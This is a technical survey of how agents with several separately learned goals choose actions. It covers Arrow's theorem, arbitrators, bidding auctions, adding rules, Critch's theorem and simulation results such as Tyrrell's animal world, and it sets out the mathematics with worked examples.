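Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, connected the scale problem to a famous result about voting. Modular reinforcement learning is the usual name for designs like Humphrys's, with several learners in one body. Bhat and colleagues argued that such learners often have conflicting goals, and that choosing an action for them is then like choosing a policy for a society. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining individual preferences into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, give the list as it applies to goals:

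- *Universality*: the rule works for any set of goals, whatever they prefer.
- *Unanimity*: if every goal prefers the same action, the agent takes it.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: whether eating beats drinking depends only on how the goals regard eating and drinking, and not on whether the agent could also sleep.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all of one goal's values by the same positive number doesn't change the choice.
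- *Non-dictatorship*: no single goal gets its way all the time.

With three or more actions, no rule satisfies all five conditions. In effect, the conditions let a rule use the order in which each goal ranks the actions but not how strongly it prefers one to another. Fear may produce the same ranking for a faint rustle as for a charging predator, so a rule that uses only rankings can't distinguish the two cases and isn't a sensible way to decide when to interrupt a meal.

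Putting the goals' values on a common scale relaxes scale invariance, because multiplying one goal's values by ten then changes its strength and should affect the choice. The other four conditions can then hold together. The adding rule satisfies all four, and so do level reports when the goals share the same actions.

Even with a perfect common scale, loss reports still break independence, because adding an action the agent doesn't choose can switch its choice between two others. Suppose action A scores 5 on goal 1 and 0 on goal 2, while B scores 3 on goal 1 and 1 on goal 2. Taking B would lose 2 on goal 1 and taking A would lose 1 on goal 2, so goal 1 wins and the agent takes A. Now add action C, which scores 5.1 on goal 1 and −5 on goal 2. C is now the best action for goal 1, but taking it would lose 6 on goal 2, while taking B would lose only 2.1 on goal 1. Goal 2 therefore wins, and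 the agent takes B.

How much the theorem matters depends on who builds the agent. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every set of goals with arbitrary units. Someone who designs all of one robot's goals can make their numbers comparable from the start, or tune them as Humphrys did. Simpkins and Isbell note that in all the earlier applications they knew of, a single team wrote the goals together on matching scales. When a programmer takes a goal that somebody else wrote for another purpose, its numbers may not be comparable with those of the other goals.

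For that situation, Bhat and colleagues proposed giving up non-dictatorship by adding a "benevolent dictator", a component that decides which goal acts. The designer would make the trade-offs between goals explicit in this component, though they left open how it should decide. It would judge the goals against a separate standard supplied by a person, rather than a common scale derived from the goals themselves.

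### Combining goals written separately

Simpkins and Isbell tested the problem and built a version of the remedy. Their simulated rabbit lives on a grid of 25 squares with a wolf and a piece of food that reappears elsewhere when the rabbit eats it. The reward for the food goal is 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step. The reward for the wolf-avoiding goal is −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. A separate score measures the rabbit's overall performance, with 1 point for eating, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step.

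The rabbit first learned under the adding rule with these rewards. The experimenters then multiplied the wolf-avoiding goal's rewards by ten, as if a programmer had replaced that goal with someone else's. The learning curves show the rabbit settling at a clearly lower score. They tried only this one mismatch, in one small world, and didn't test a winner-take-all rule based on reports. The result is unsurprising given the arithmetic, but it confirms that learning doesn't correct the mismatch by itself.

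Their dictator, *Arbi-Q*, works like the learned switch in Humphrys's comparison, using the overall score to learn which goal to follow in each state. It never uses the goals' values, so multiplying them by ten can't affect it. With or without matched rewards, it scored about as high in the experiment as the adding rule did with matched rewards. It learns to follow the wolf-avoiding goal when the wolf is near and the food goal when the wolf is far away.

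Arbi-Q is still winner-take-all because one goal has full control at each step, but control no longer goes to the goal with the strongest report. The designer also has to write an overall reward, the kind of single measure that a modular design might have been meant to avoid. The learning problem can also become large again. The wolf, the food and the rabbit can be in 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 arrangements, so a single learner with four actions would need 62,500 values. An arbitrator choosing between two goals would need 31,250, unless it can use a simpler description of the state.

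Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found another weakness of winner-take-all choice. In their rabbit world, the predator is almost always close behind. If the arbitrator selects the food goal, the rabbit ignores the predator and may die, and if it selects the goal of avoiding the predator, the rabbit doesn't gather food. Their own arbitrator, GRACIAS, gives each goal a weight between 0 and 1 in every state, adds up the weighted values and takes the action with the highest total, which can be a compromise between the goals. It learns the weights from an overall reward, so it can give less weight to a goal whose values are too large.

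Gupta and colleagues compared the methods in the rabbit world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert. With mismatched rewards, plain adding settled on poor behaviour in all three. The mismatch did not affect Arbi-Q, but it learned slowly and also settled on poor behaviour. GRACIAS did well, and a single learner with no separate goals eventually did about as well but took longer. For the main comparison, they picked reward settings on which plain adding had failed, so the results show that a mismatch can seriously harm performance, but not how often it would. GRACIAS is also an adding rule, with weights that depend on the state, so its success supports that kind of adding rather than winner-take-all choice.

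### When reports can grow

The reports discussed so far have been accurate, though perhaps in the wrong units. Humphrys's goals couldn't exaggerate because a fixed formula turned their values into reports. Suppose instead that each goal learns what to report, and that learning favours whatever brings that goal more reward. A higher report wins control more often and carries no penalty, so every goal's reports will rise, even if no goal has a model of the others. Once all the reports reach the highest number allowed, the selector can do no better than choose at random.

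*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) describes a simulated robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Each request for food is a separate goal, and the goals bid for control of the robot. When bids carried no penalty, all the goals overbid and the robot performed worse.

One way to discourage high reports of strength is to give each goal a limited budget. *Auction-Based Scheduling* (2023) proposes a scheme for two goals in which the higher bidder chooses the action and pays its bid to the other. Suppose both goals start with 10 and the first wins by bidding 6 against 3. The first now has 4 and the second has 16, so the second can win the next turn with any bid above 4. Neither goal can monopolise the agent, because each winning bid is added to the other goal's budget.

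Budgets also deal with the problem of multiplying a goal's values by ten, because a goal with larger values has no more money to spend and so can't win every contest. But the starting budgets determine how much influence each goal has, and somebody must still set them. A goal that has just spent its money may also be unable to bid when something urgent comes up.

Shabadi and Mallik instead subtracted a penalty for bidding from each goal's own reward. In one version the penalty applies only to the winner, and in the other it applies to every goal. They analysed the bids using the *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no bidder could do better by changing its own bid alone. The key quantity in their analysis is a goal's *control gain*, which is close to a loss report. It is the difference between what the goal can expect if it wins control and what it can expect if it loses to the rival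 whose actions suit it least.

If only the winner pays, the goal with the largest control gain wins in any equilibrium without randomised bids, provided that its lead exceeds the cost of raising a bid by one and the bidding limit is high enough. If another goal were winning, the goal with the largest gain could profitably outbid it. If every goal pays and there are at least three, the two with the most to gain randomise their bids and the rest bid nothing. The leading goal then wins with probability 1 − *G*₂/(2*G*₁), where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the largest and second-largest gains. With gains of 10 and 4, it wins 80% of the time.

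### Paying the runner-up's price

A second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, removes the incentive to exaggerate because the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Take a bidder for whom winning is worth 5. If the best rival bid is 3, a bid of 5 and a bid of 50 both win at a price of 3, so exaggerating gains nothing. If the best rival bid is 7, a bid of 50 wins at a price of 7, a loss of 2. Bidding less than 5 doesn't lower the price and risks losing an auction worth winning. So bidding the true value is best whatever the others do.

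In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) built agents out of such auctions. Each part of the agent can do one thing, such as move left, and at every step the parts bid for the right to act. Their first theorem assumes that each part values winning at the total reward the whole agent can expect if that part acts now and the agent chooses as well as possible afterwards. Each part then does best by bidding that value, and because the part with the best action bids highest, the whole agent behaves optimally.

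The parts start without these values, so Chang and colleagues replaced them with payments between the parts. The winner collects any reward its action brings, plus the next step's winning bid, slightly discounted, as if it had sold the new situation to the next winner. A reward at the end of a long sequence so gradually raises the bids of the parts that act early in it. The guarantee is weaker because a part's income now depends on later bids. Truthful bidding is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is no longer the best strategy against every possible set of rival bids.

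Trade also allows bubbles. The earlier winner receives the highest bid at the next step, but the next winner pays only the second-highest. A part can therefore bid far more than an opportunity is worth at no cost to itself, which inflates the earlier winner's income. Chang and colleagues solve this by giving every part a clone with the same ability. If both bid truthfully, the two highest bids are equal and the payments balance. Their main theorem is that truthful bidding is an equilibrium in this cloned system and that the winner pays exactly what it bid.

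Truthful bidding is an equilibrium, but not necessarily the only one. In the paper's example without clones, winning is worth 1 to one part and 2 to another, but they bid 100 and 0. The first part wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to displace it, so neither has a reason to change its bid, and the part that values winning less keeps acting indefinitely. Clones make this outcome less likely by adding a competitor with similar values. Experiments are needed to show whether learning finds the truthful bids.

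In the simplest test, four actions gave fixed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The cloned parts learned to bid closest to these amounts, and the agent chose better than under the alternatives, which included an auction where winners paid their own bids. In a harder test, the agent moved along a row of states with a reward of 0.8 only at the far end. None of the systems without clones learned to go straight there. Clones weren't always enough, because bids varied randomly and two clones seldom bid the same amount. Under a payment scheme that let the seller receive more than the buyer paid, the part for moving away from the reward outbid the part for moving towards it. The best scheme gave the seller only the second-highest bid.

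Another experiment gave the agent three ready-made skills: opening a door, reaching a green goal and reaching a blue one. After the researchers moved the reward from the green goal to the blue one, the auction-based agent adapted significantly faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills. A follow-up paper, *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), proposed a formal criterion for this modularity, meaning that a learner can revise how it makes one decision without disturbing the others.

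### Do payments produce the best total?

Chang and colleagues showed in 2020 that a winner-take-all contest can maximise a single total when the strengths it compares are already measured in that total. All the parts of their system draw their income from one overall reward, so their bids, if truthful, are estimates of the same total. These parts, such as one that moves left, are not goals in the way that hunger and safety are.

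When goals have separate rewards, an auction for control of the agent may not maximise their total value. In an ordinary auction, selling a painting to the person who values it most maximises the bidders' total value, because the painting is worth nothing to those who don't get it. But goals that lose control of an agent are still affected by the winner's action. In Humphrys's example with seven goals, one stood to lose 10 and the other six stood to lose 2 each. In a second-price auction with these losses as bids, the first goal would win at a price of 2, and the other six would lose 12 between them.

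Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge the same limitation. If one cat is about to leave and the others are together in the opposite corner, their robot may go to the single urgent cat even though feeding the group would earn more. They describe the auction as a greedy approximation to the best total. Even so, it did well in practice. They scored the robot by requests met minus requests expired, averaged over ten runs, and trained it with eight cats:

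| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Auction, every goal pays | 72.52 |
| Single learner, best version | 51.78 |
| Auction, only the winner pays | 49.44 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.27 |

As in Humphrys's experiment, the single learner probably scored lower because the task was hard to learn. In the Atari game Assault, both auctions beat the single learner even though most bids were zero and control was close to random, so splitting the task into separate goals may have helped more than the bidding did.

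The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, from economics, uses payments to maximise total value when losers care about the outcome. Every bidder reports a value for every option, the mechanism selects the option with the highest sum, and each bidder pays the amount by which its report leaves the others worse off. Truthful reporting is again the best strategy. Applied to goals, the mechanism is the adding rule plus payments, which are needed because a goal can gain by exaggerating under the adding rule too.

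Truthful reports don't put different goals' values on a common scale, however. When payments are deducted from a goal's own reward, a goal whose values are ten times larger can truthfully bid ten times as much. Shabadi and Mallik mostly avoided this problem because their goals were copies with identical rewards. When they added a different kind of goal, recharging the robot's battery, they gave its bids a boost that depended on the battery level.

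## What adding the goals together does

Once the goals' values are on a common scale, an agent can add them up in two ways. It can add up each action's current value for each goal, take the action with the highest total, and repeat this at each step. Or it can add up the value of a whole course of action for each goal, weighting the possible outcomes by their probabilities, and follow the course with the highest total. Only the second method maximises expected utility. An agent using the first can get stuck between its goals, but that isn't a flaw in expected utility.

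### Stuck between food and water

In the simplest case, an agent gets stuck because it treats its goals as forces and adds them. Equal pulls to the left and right sum to zero, so the agent stays where it is. Adding learned action values can also leave it stuck, even though those values already account for the future.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which adding the goals' values together makes an animal wait forever. The numbers here have been added to the paper's example. The animal can eat, drink or wait, and either eating or drinking ends the episode, so it can't do both. Eating is worth 1 to the food goal, drinking is worth 0.8 to the water goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Waiting is worth 0.9 to the food goal and 0.72 to the water goal, because each value is calculated as if the animal will satisfy that goal at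 the next step. Adding the two goals' values gives 1.62 for waiting, 1 for eating and 0.8 for drinking, so the animal waits. The totals are the same at every later step, so it never eats or drinks.

With rewards of *r*₁ and *r*₂, waiting has a total of γ(*r*₁ + *r*₂). If this is more than either reward alone, the animal waits forever, whereas a winner-take-all agent would eat. If the rewards are equal, any γ above 0.5 is enough to cause the waiting. This resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't decide between food and water, but here the two options don't have to be equally good. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because there is no tie for the highest total.

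Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They prove that attractors can't occur if no action is ever worse for any goal than wasting a turn. That condition fails in most tasks that involve moving around, because a step towards the water is often a step away from the food.

An agent that maximises expected utility values waiting by what will actually follow. Waiting forever is worth 0 and eating is worth 1, so it eats. Suppose the animal can have both food and water, and whichever it takes second arrives two steps after the first. Eating first is worth 1 + 0.9² × 0.8 = 1.65, and drinking first is worth 0.8 + 0.9² × 1 = 1.61, so the maximiser plans to eat first and then drink.

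### Making the predictions add up

The animal gets stuck because each goal's values are calculated as if that goal will choose every later action. Humphrys had noticed the problem and suggested training a single learner on the sum of the rewards. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) instead keeps a separate learner for each goal, trained on that goal's rewards. Each learner sends its value for every action to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. The agent behaves worse than it could if the learners use Q-learning, but achieves the best possible total reward if they use Sarsa, another standard method.

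The two methods differ in one term. Q-learning's update includes γ max *Q*ᵢ(*y*, *b*), the discounted value of the best action for goal *i* in the new state. Sarsa's uses γ *Q*ᵢ(*y*, *b*) instead, where *b* is the action the whole agent takes next. Suppose the animal in the example will eat at the next step. Under Sarsa, waiting is still worth 0.9 for the food goal but 0 for the water goal, so its total is 0.9 and the animal eats straight away.

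Laroche and colleagues show why this works. If *b* is always the action with the highest sum, the goals' updates add up to exactly the update that a single Q-learner would make if its reward were the sum of theirs. With separate Q-learning, the agent adds up each goal's maximum instead of taking the maximum of the sum. The result is never too low, and it tends to be too high when the goals disagree about what to do next.

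The goals' values can be added correctly even if they are based on a wrong prediction of how the agent will act later, as long as they are all based on the same prediction. Laroche and colleagues also consider calculating every goal's value as if the agent will act at random from then on. Adding these values doesn't create attractors, but it makes the agent short-sighted, because its plans can't rely on it acting sensibly later. Sanner and Boutilier (2006), in *Practical Linear Value-approximation Techniques for First-order MDPs*, use the same arithmetic in planning problems with many objects, such as getting every truck to its destination.

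The proof for Sarsa assumes that the learner for each goal observes the whole state. This limits one advantage of separate goals, which is that each learner can learn from just the parts of the state that matter to its goal. A learner that can't observe the predator can't predict when the agent will run from it. In that case, Laroche and colleagues write, the learners' value estimates may never settle.

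The flaw in separate Q-learning doesn't always prevent good results. Laroche and colleagues used a simplified Ms. Pac-Man in which the player collects fruit in a maze of 76 squares. In an earlier study of this game, separate Q-learners for each goal learned faster and reached a better solution than several single learners. In the new experiments, the separate Q-learners became very unstable once there was some noise, while learners that took the agent's actual choices into account scored about as well and coped with the noise.

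### What the strongest report wastes

A winner-take-all agent could also use Sarsa, so that its goals predicted what they would really get. It would still lose something, and the loss is easiest to see where there is nothing to predict. Suppose an agent with two goals meets two states, X and Y, equally often, and every reward arrives at once:

| Action | X: goal 1 | X: goal 2 | Y: goal 1 | Y: goal 2 |
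|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| c | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In state X, goal 1 favours a and goal 2 favours b. With level reports, goal 1 wins by 1 to 0.9. Loss reports give the same numbers, because each goal gets nothing from the other's favourite. The agent therefore takes a. In state Y the goals swap roles, so goal 2 wins and the agent takes a again. Each goal gets 1 over the two states, but would have got 1.6 if the agent had taken c both times.

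Neither choice is dominated by itself, because any action other than a would be worse for goal 1 in state X, and any action other than the one chosen would be worse for goal 2 in state Y. No single winner-take-all choice is dominated, unless the winning goal has two equally good favourites and the agent takes the one that is worse for another goal. But the two choices together are dominated, because taking c both times is better for both goals.

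Winner-take-all choice can waste value even when there is no compromise action. Suppose there are three goals and two actions. Action *a* gives the goals 1, 0 and 0, and action *b* gives them 0, 0.9 and 0.9. The highest value is 1, so the agent takes *a*, although *b* is better for two of the three goals. If the agent meets three such states, and *a* is best for a different goal each time, each goal gets a total of 1. Taking *b* every time would have given each goal 1.8. The gap widens with more goals. With eleven goals, ten of which get 0.9 from *b* in each state, each goal's total over eleven states is 1 if the agent always takes *a* and 9 if it always takes *b*.

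A rule can avoid one of these losses and not the other. In Humphrys, in *Full list of action selection methods*, the rules fall into two groups, those that search all the actions for a compromise and those that consider only the goals' favourites. A rule must also either compare single goals or add across them. The two examples show the effect of each choice:

| Rule | Two goals, state X | Three goals |
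|---|---|---|
| Strongest report wins | a | a |
| Smallest worst loss, any action | c | a |
| Highest total, favourites only | a | b |
| Highest total, any action | c | b |

Searching every action finds the compromise, and adding gives allied goals their combined weight. Only the full adding rule does both.

### The weights behind an undominated policy

These examples are instances of a general result about policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every situation the agent might meet. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves the result for two people who share a machine, but the mathematics also applies to two goals that share an agent. If the agent can choose between policies at random, every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of the goals' expected values. If the agent also evaluates both goals using the same beliefs, the weights stay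 the same in every state. Critch notes that this recovers a formula of the economist John Harsanyi.

The proof is geometric. Plot each policy as a point, with goal 1's expected total on one axis and goal 2's on the other. Tossing a coin at the start to decide between two policies gives a point on the straight line between them, so the points for all policies and mixtures fill a shape with no dents. The undominated policies lie along its upper right edge. At any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that touches the shape and has no part of the shape beyond it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

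If an agent can't choose between policies at random, a policy that no other policy dominates can still fail to maximise any weighted sum of the goals. Suppose the agent has three policies, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two goals. None of them dominates another, but the third doesn't maximise any weighted sum. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two would give (0.5, 0.5) on average, which dominates the third.

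The winner-take-all agent's choices in states X and Y fail the theorem's test. With weights that add up to 1, action a is best in state X only if goal 1 has a weight of at least 0.8, and best in state Y only if goal 2 has a weight of at least 0.8, so no fixed pair of weights makes it best in both states. Action c is best in both states for any weight on goal 1 between 0.2 and 0.8.

The test also finds waste that is harder to spot. Suppose state X comes up nine times in ten. The winner-take-all agent then gives goal 1 an average of 0.9 and goal 2 an average of 0.1. Always taking c would give each goal 0.8, which is worse for goal 1, so that policy no longer dominates the agent's. But some other policy must dominate it, because no fixed weights fit the agent's choices. One such policy is to take c in state Y and on a random tenth of visits to state X, which gives goal 1 an average of 0.962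 and goal 2 an average of 0.152.

The theorem holds without a common scale, because testing whether a policy is dominated only requires comparing each goal's results with that same goal's results under another policy. Multiplying the food goal's values by ten and dividing its weight by ten doesn't change the agent's behaviour. So even someone who thinks food and safety have no common measure has reason to accept that an undominated agent acts as if it had one. The theorem doesn't determine which weights are right, and the agent doesn't have to calculate with weights.

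An animal can care more about water at some times of day than at others, even with fixed weights. A drink has a higher value under the water goal when the animal is thirsty, so the weight on that goal's values doesn't have to change.

Being undominated is also a low standard. Critch points out that a policy that serves one player and ignores the other meets it. An agent that always obeyed its food goal would be undominated, apart from ties, even though it might soon die of thirst. The winner-take-all agent wastes value because it changes the weights, giving a goal all the weight in one state and none in the next.

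### When goals have different beliefs

Critch's main result is an exception to fixed weights. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance of looking green, and Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. If it always splits the cake in half, each gets 20.

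A robot cannot do this by looking at the cake and then maximising a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. The weights have to change for the robot to favour Alice after red and Bob after green. Critch proves that each person's weight must shift in proportion to how well their beliefs predicted what the robot observed, which in effect settles a bet between Alice and Bob. If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become nine to one in Alice's favour.

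This result gives little support to winner-take-all choice, because the weights change with the goals' predictions, not with the strength of their preferences. Critch also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Within one body, predictions will more often differ because each goal has different sensory information, as in Humphrys's work, and sharing that information would usually be better.

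### Tyrrell's animal

The examples show that winner-take-all choice can be wasteful, but they don't show how often it would be wasteful in practice. The best-known test is a simulated world that Toby Tyrrell built for his 1993 thesis at the University of Edinburgh. Bryson describes it in detail in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*. A small male animal has to find water and three kinds of nutrition, escape from cats and birds of prey, avoid hazards such as cliffs and wandering herds, keep clean, sleep in its den and find mates. It usually misperceives anything that isn't right next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates in its life.

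The most successful of the five designs Tyrrell compared was his own extension of a robot controller by Rosenblatt and Payton, and he considered his version nearly optimal. In his design, every need sends signals down through a network, and the design decides only when the signals reach the individual actions at the bottom. It can therefore choose an action that serves several needs, while a design that picks one need first ignores the others when it chooses an action.

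This result supports keeping all the needs involved until the end, but it doesn't support the adding rule, because Tyrrell's design doesn't simply add. Where several signals meet, his rule picks the strongest one in favour of an action and the strongest one against it. Bryson reports that this did significantly better than a plain sum.

Bryson then entered a design called Edmund in the same world. It has a list of drives in order of priority, each with conditions that trigger it, and it attends to the highest one that is triggered. Looking around for predators and heading home in the evening both rank high, but each drops out for several cycles after it has acted, which gives lower drives a turn. An early version had one behaviour that could compromise between needs, and Bryson later removed it. These are the average numbers of matings, from more than 6,600 simulated lives:

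| World | Edmund | Tyrrell's design | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's design, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund did better in three of the four worlds, and by a wide margin when food was scarce. Tyrrell's design did better in the third variant, where activities such as running and mating used much less energy. The difference across Tyrrell's four original worlds combined was not statistically significant.

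The comparison isn't quite even, because Bryson tuned one program, Edmund, and left Tyrrell's unchanged. Bryson watched the animal's mistakes and corrected them one by one, then ran 4,400 trials with random settings for six thresholds. The best settings raised the score by 25%. Bryson attributes the result to Edmund's simpler design, which was easier to get right. Edmund had 26 thresholds, only six of which departed from a few standard values, while Tyrrell's network had 264 weights.

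Edmund is not a winner-take-all agent in the sense used here either, because its drives don't compete by sending reports. Its success shows that an agent can ignore most of its needs at any moment and still do well if its priorities are carefully arranged. A priority list worked much less well in Humphrys's house, so success may depend heavily on how the priorities are arranged.

### How much a compromise gains

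Tyrrell thought compromise actions were an important part of his design's success. Frederick Crabbe examined the value of compromise directly in the 2000s. In his simulations, an agent could head for either of two targets, and either might vanish before the agent arrived. Heading between them kept both within reach. Crabbe worked out the best possible behaviour and compared it with simple rules that head straight for one target. The best behaviour did include compromises, but it did surprisingly little better than the simple rules. He extended the work to cases where one of the goals is to avoid something in a paper for the workshop proceedings *Modeling Natural Action Selection*.

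Crabbe's result makes the example with states X and Y look less typical. An action that achieves 80% of the best possible value for each of two goals is very useful, but moving in a direction halfway between food and water may achieve far less. The result has less bearing on the example with three goals, where the better action already ranked first for two of them. It also applies only to single movements. Planning a route that reaches both food and water is a different kind of compromise and could be much more useful.

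People seem to compromise too rarely when they pursue two goals at once. In *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit*, participants collected points towards two goals, and the researchers compared their choices with those of an optimal agent. In 29% of the relevant trials in the easy condition, participants concentrated on one goal when advancing both would have been better. They almost never made the opposite mistake. In the medium condition, the figures were 28% and 6%. Participants may have worked through the goals one at a time on purpose, to keep the task simple, so these results don't show that the strongest goal alone determined their choices.

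Other evidence suggests that people can combine conflicting concerns consistently. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022) studied people who chose compromises between conflicting moral values, and tested whether each person's choices could have come from maximising a single measure of rightness. In each of three versions of the task, about 60% of these people passed without a single violation. Almost none of the simulated agents that responded to incentives partly at random did as well. A person could pass the test without adding values together, but a procedure that let a different value decide each situation would have trouble passing it.

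### One learner or several

More recent experiments test whether an agent learns better with a separate learner for each need. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared two agents in a grid with a different resource in each corner. Each agent had four internal levels, like blood sugar or hydration, which started at 0.5 and fell a little at every step. The aim was to bring them all to 5 and keep them there. One agent was a single learner, rewarded for reducing an overall measure of how far the levels were from their targets. The other had four learners, each rewarded for bringing its own level closer to the target.

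The agent with four learners added the learners' values for each action and took the action with the highest total, so it wasn't a winner-take-all agent. The experiment therefore compares two ways of serving all the needs together and isn't evidence for letting the strongest need decide. The learners also used Q-learning, which makes the assumption about future control that Russell and Zimdars had warned against. The discount factor of 0.5 may have reduced the effect of this assumption, because rewards more than a few steps away hardly counted.

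The agent with a single learner needed a long period of random actions at the start to find out where things were, and it did better the longer this period lasted. The agent with four separate learners did as well as the best single learners, or better, with almost no random actions. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also helps the agent explore for the others. When hunger draws the agent to the food, the learner for thirst finds out what is there.

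Halfway through another run, the experimenters fixed one of the levels at 20, far above anything the agent had seen. The agent with four learners kept the other three levels steady, but the change badly disrupted the single learner's control of them, and it didn't clearly recover. The reward formula may explain part of this. The single learner's overall measure was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four distances from target. With one distance stuck at 15, moving another level from 2 away to 1 away reduces the measure by about 0.03. If the other three levels were on target, the same improvement would reduce it by 3. The single learner therefore got about a ninetieth of the reward for the same improvement, while the separate learners' rewards for it didn't change. A single learner whose reward was the plain sum of the four separate rewards would have been a fairer comparison.

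The group's longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to various environments. Agents with separate learners again explored without being made to and coped better with changes in their environment. They also held up better as the number of needs grew. The researchers attribute this partly to the exploration and partly to more efficient learning, since each learner has a simpler task.

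A single learner can manage easier versions of the task. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an agent with one learner, learning from its internal state alone, kept two needs in balance and continued to explore and forage. Two needs may be too few for separate learners to make much difference.

Some of the benefit may come from having several learners, whatever their goals. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) calls groups of learners working on the same task a promising way for an agent to adapt to a changing world without losing what it has already learned. An agent can select one learner at a time or combine them with weights, so both designs can have this advantage.

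When separate learners' values are unreliable, the way an agent combines them matters more. *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense* (d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso, 2018) tests this in a game where the player collects some objects and avoids others. It argues that plain adding can fail when the learners favour contradictory actions, and that taking the single highest value ignores learners that may still matter. Its own method gives more weight to nearby objects. An agent using this method scored nearly 100% when trained in a fixed layout and tested in random ones, compared with 70% for a system that used plain adding. The method also changed which learners received each reward, so the weighting doesn't explain all of the improvement.

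Critch's theorem is about what the goals actually get from a policy, so it need not conflict with weights that change with distance, or with the changing weights in GRACIAS, the arbitrator that Gupta and colleagues built. A learner that values a distant object as if nothing else will affect the agent on the way there gets the value wrong, and reducing that learner's weight can partly correct the mistake.

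## Distance and delay

A goal's report can rise or fall just because the agent has moved. With the discount factor of 0.6 from Humphrys's experiments, a reward of 10 that is four steps away is worth 1.3, while a reward of 3 that is one step away is worth 1.8. If the goals seeking these rewards compete through level reports, the agent goes to the smaller reward. A reward must be 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as large to make up for each extra step, so a reward of 10 can beat a reward of 3 from two steps further away, but not from three.

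A report that rises as the agent approaches a reward helps the agent finish what it has started, as Humphrys noted of loss reports. But a small reward that appears nearby can take control from a larger one further away. Under discounting, the lower report for a distant reward reflects a real loss from waiting. A designer can also make the report for an object fall with distance whether or not the agent loses anything by waiting, and then a high report may mean only that something is near.

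### A simulated agent with three targets

In 2019 the blogger moridinamael posted a small simulation of a winner-take-all agent on the forum LessWrong. The agent moves around a flat plane and can't learn. Each of its goals is either to reach a place or to avoid one. At every step the agent considers ten random one-unit moves and makes the one with the highest value that any single goal assigns. Once the agent comes within a set distance of a target, the goal for that target stops affecting its choices, then gradually regains its influence.

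In the first run, the agent had three targets and a mild aversion to a fourth location. It kept travelling around the triangle of targets, sometimes in a regular circuit and sometimes doubling back. It alternated between goals because the one it had just satisfied had no influence on its next choice.

Moridinamael then changed one thing at a time. When the aversion was above a certain strength, the agent never again reached the target nearest the place it avoided, although the goal for that target was still active. In another run, the agent carried a mildly attractive object that never satisfied it for long, and the agent zigzagged, got stuck and went back to targets it had just visited. Adding a strong new target elsewhere drew the agent away from the original three, which it had been visiting steadily.

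To illustrate these results, suppose a target has a pull of 10 on contact, and the pull shrinks by a fifth with each step of distance.

- *The abandoned target.* Two steps from the target, its pull is 6.4. If the only route passes the unpleasant place at that point, an aversion of 6.3 there has no effect and an aversion of 6.5 turns the agent back every time. The change is abrupt because a losing report has no influence.
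- *The object that is always close.* An object with a constant pull of 2 beats any target more than seven steps away. The target the agent has just left is the nearest one, so as its goal recovers it may be the first to exceed 2, which would explain why the agent kept going back.
- *The strong new goal.* A target with three times the pull of the others wins even when a rival is four steps nearer.

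Other variations had less to do with distance. A preference for moving around made the agent's path erratic, and a preference for company kept two agents together. Letting an agent look two steps ahead instead of one made no clear difference.

In one experiment, Moridinamael added up the reports of all the goals that the agent was ignoring, called the total "suffering", and searched at random for a new goal that would reduce it over the agent's lifetime. The most stable solution was an overwhelming aversion that made the agent run away from everything it wanted. The goals' reports were weak when the agent was far from its targets, so the total stayed low. Low reports are therefore a poor measure of how well an agent is doing, since they can simply mean that it is far from its targets.

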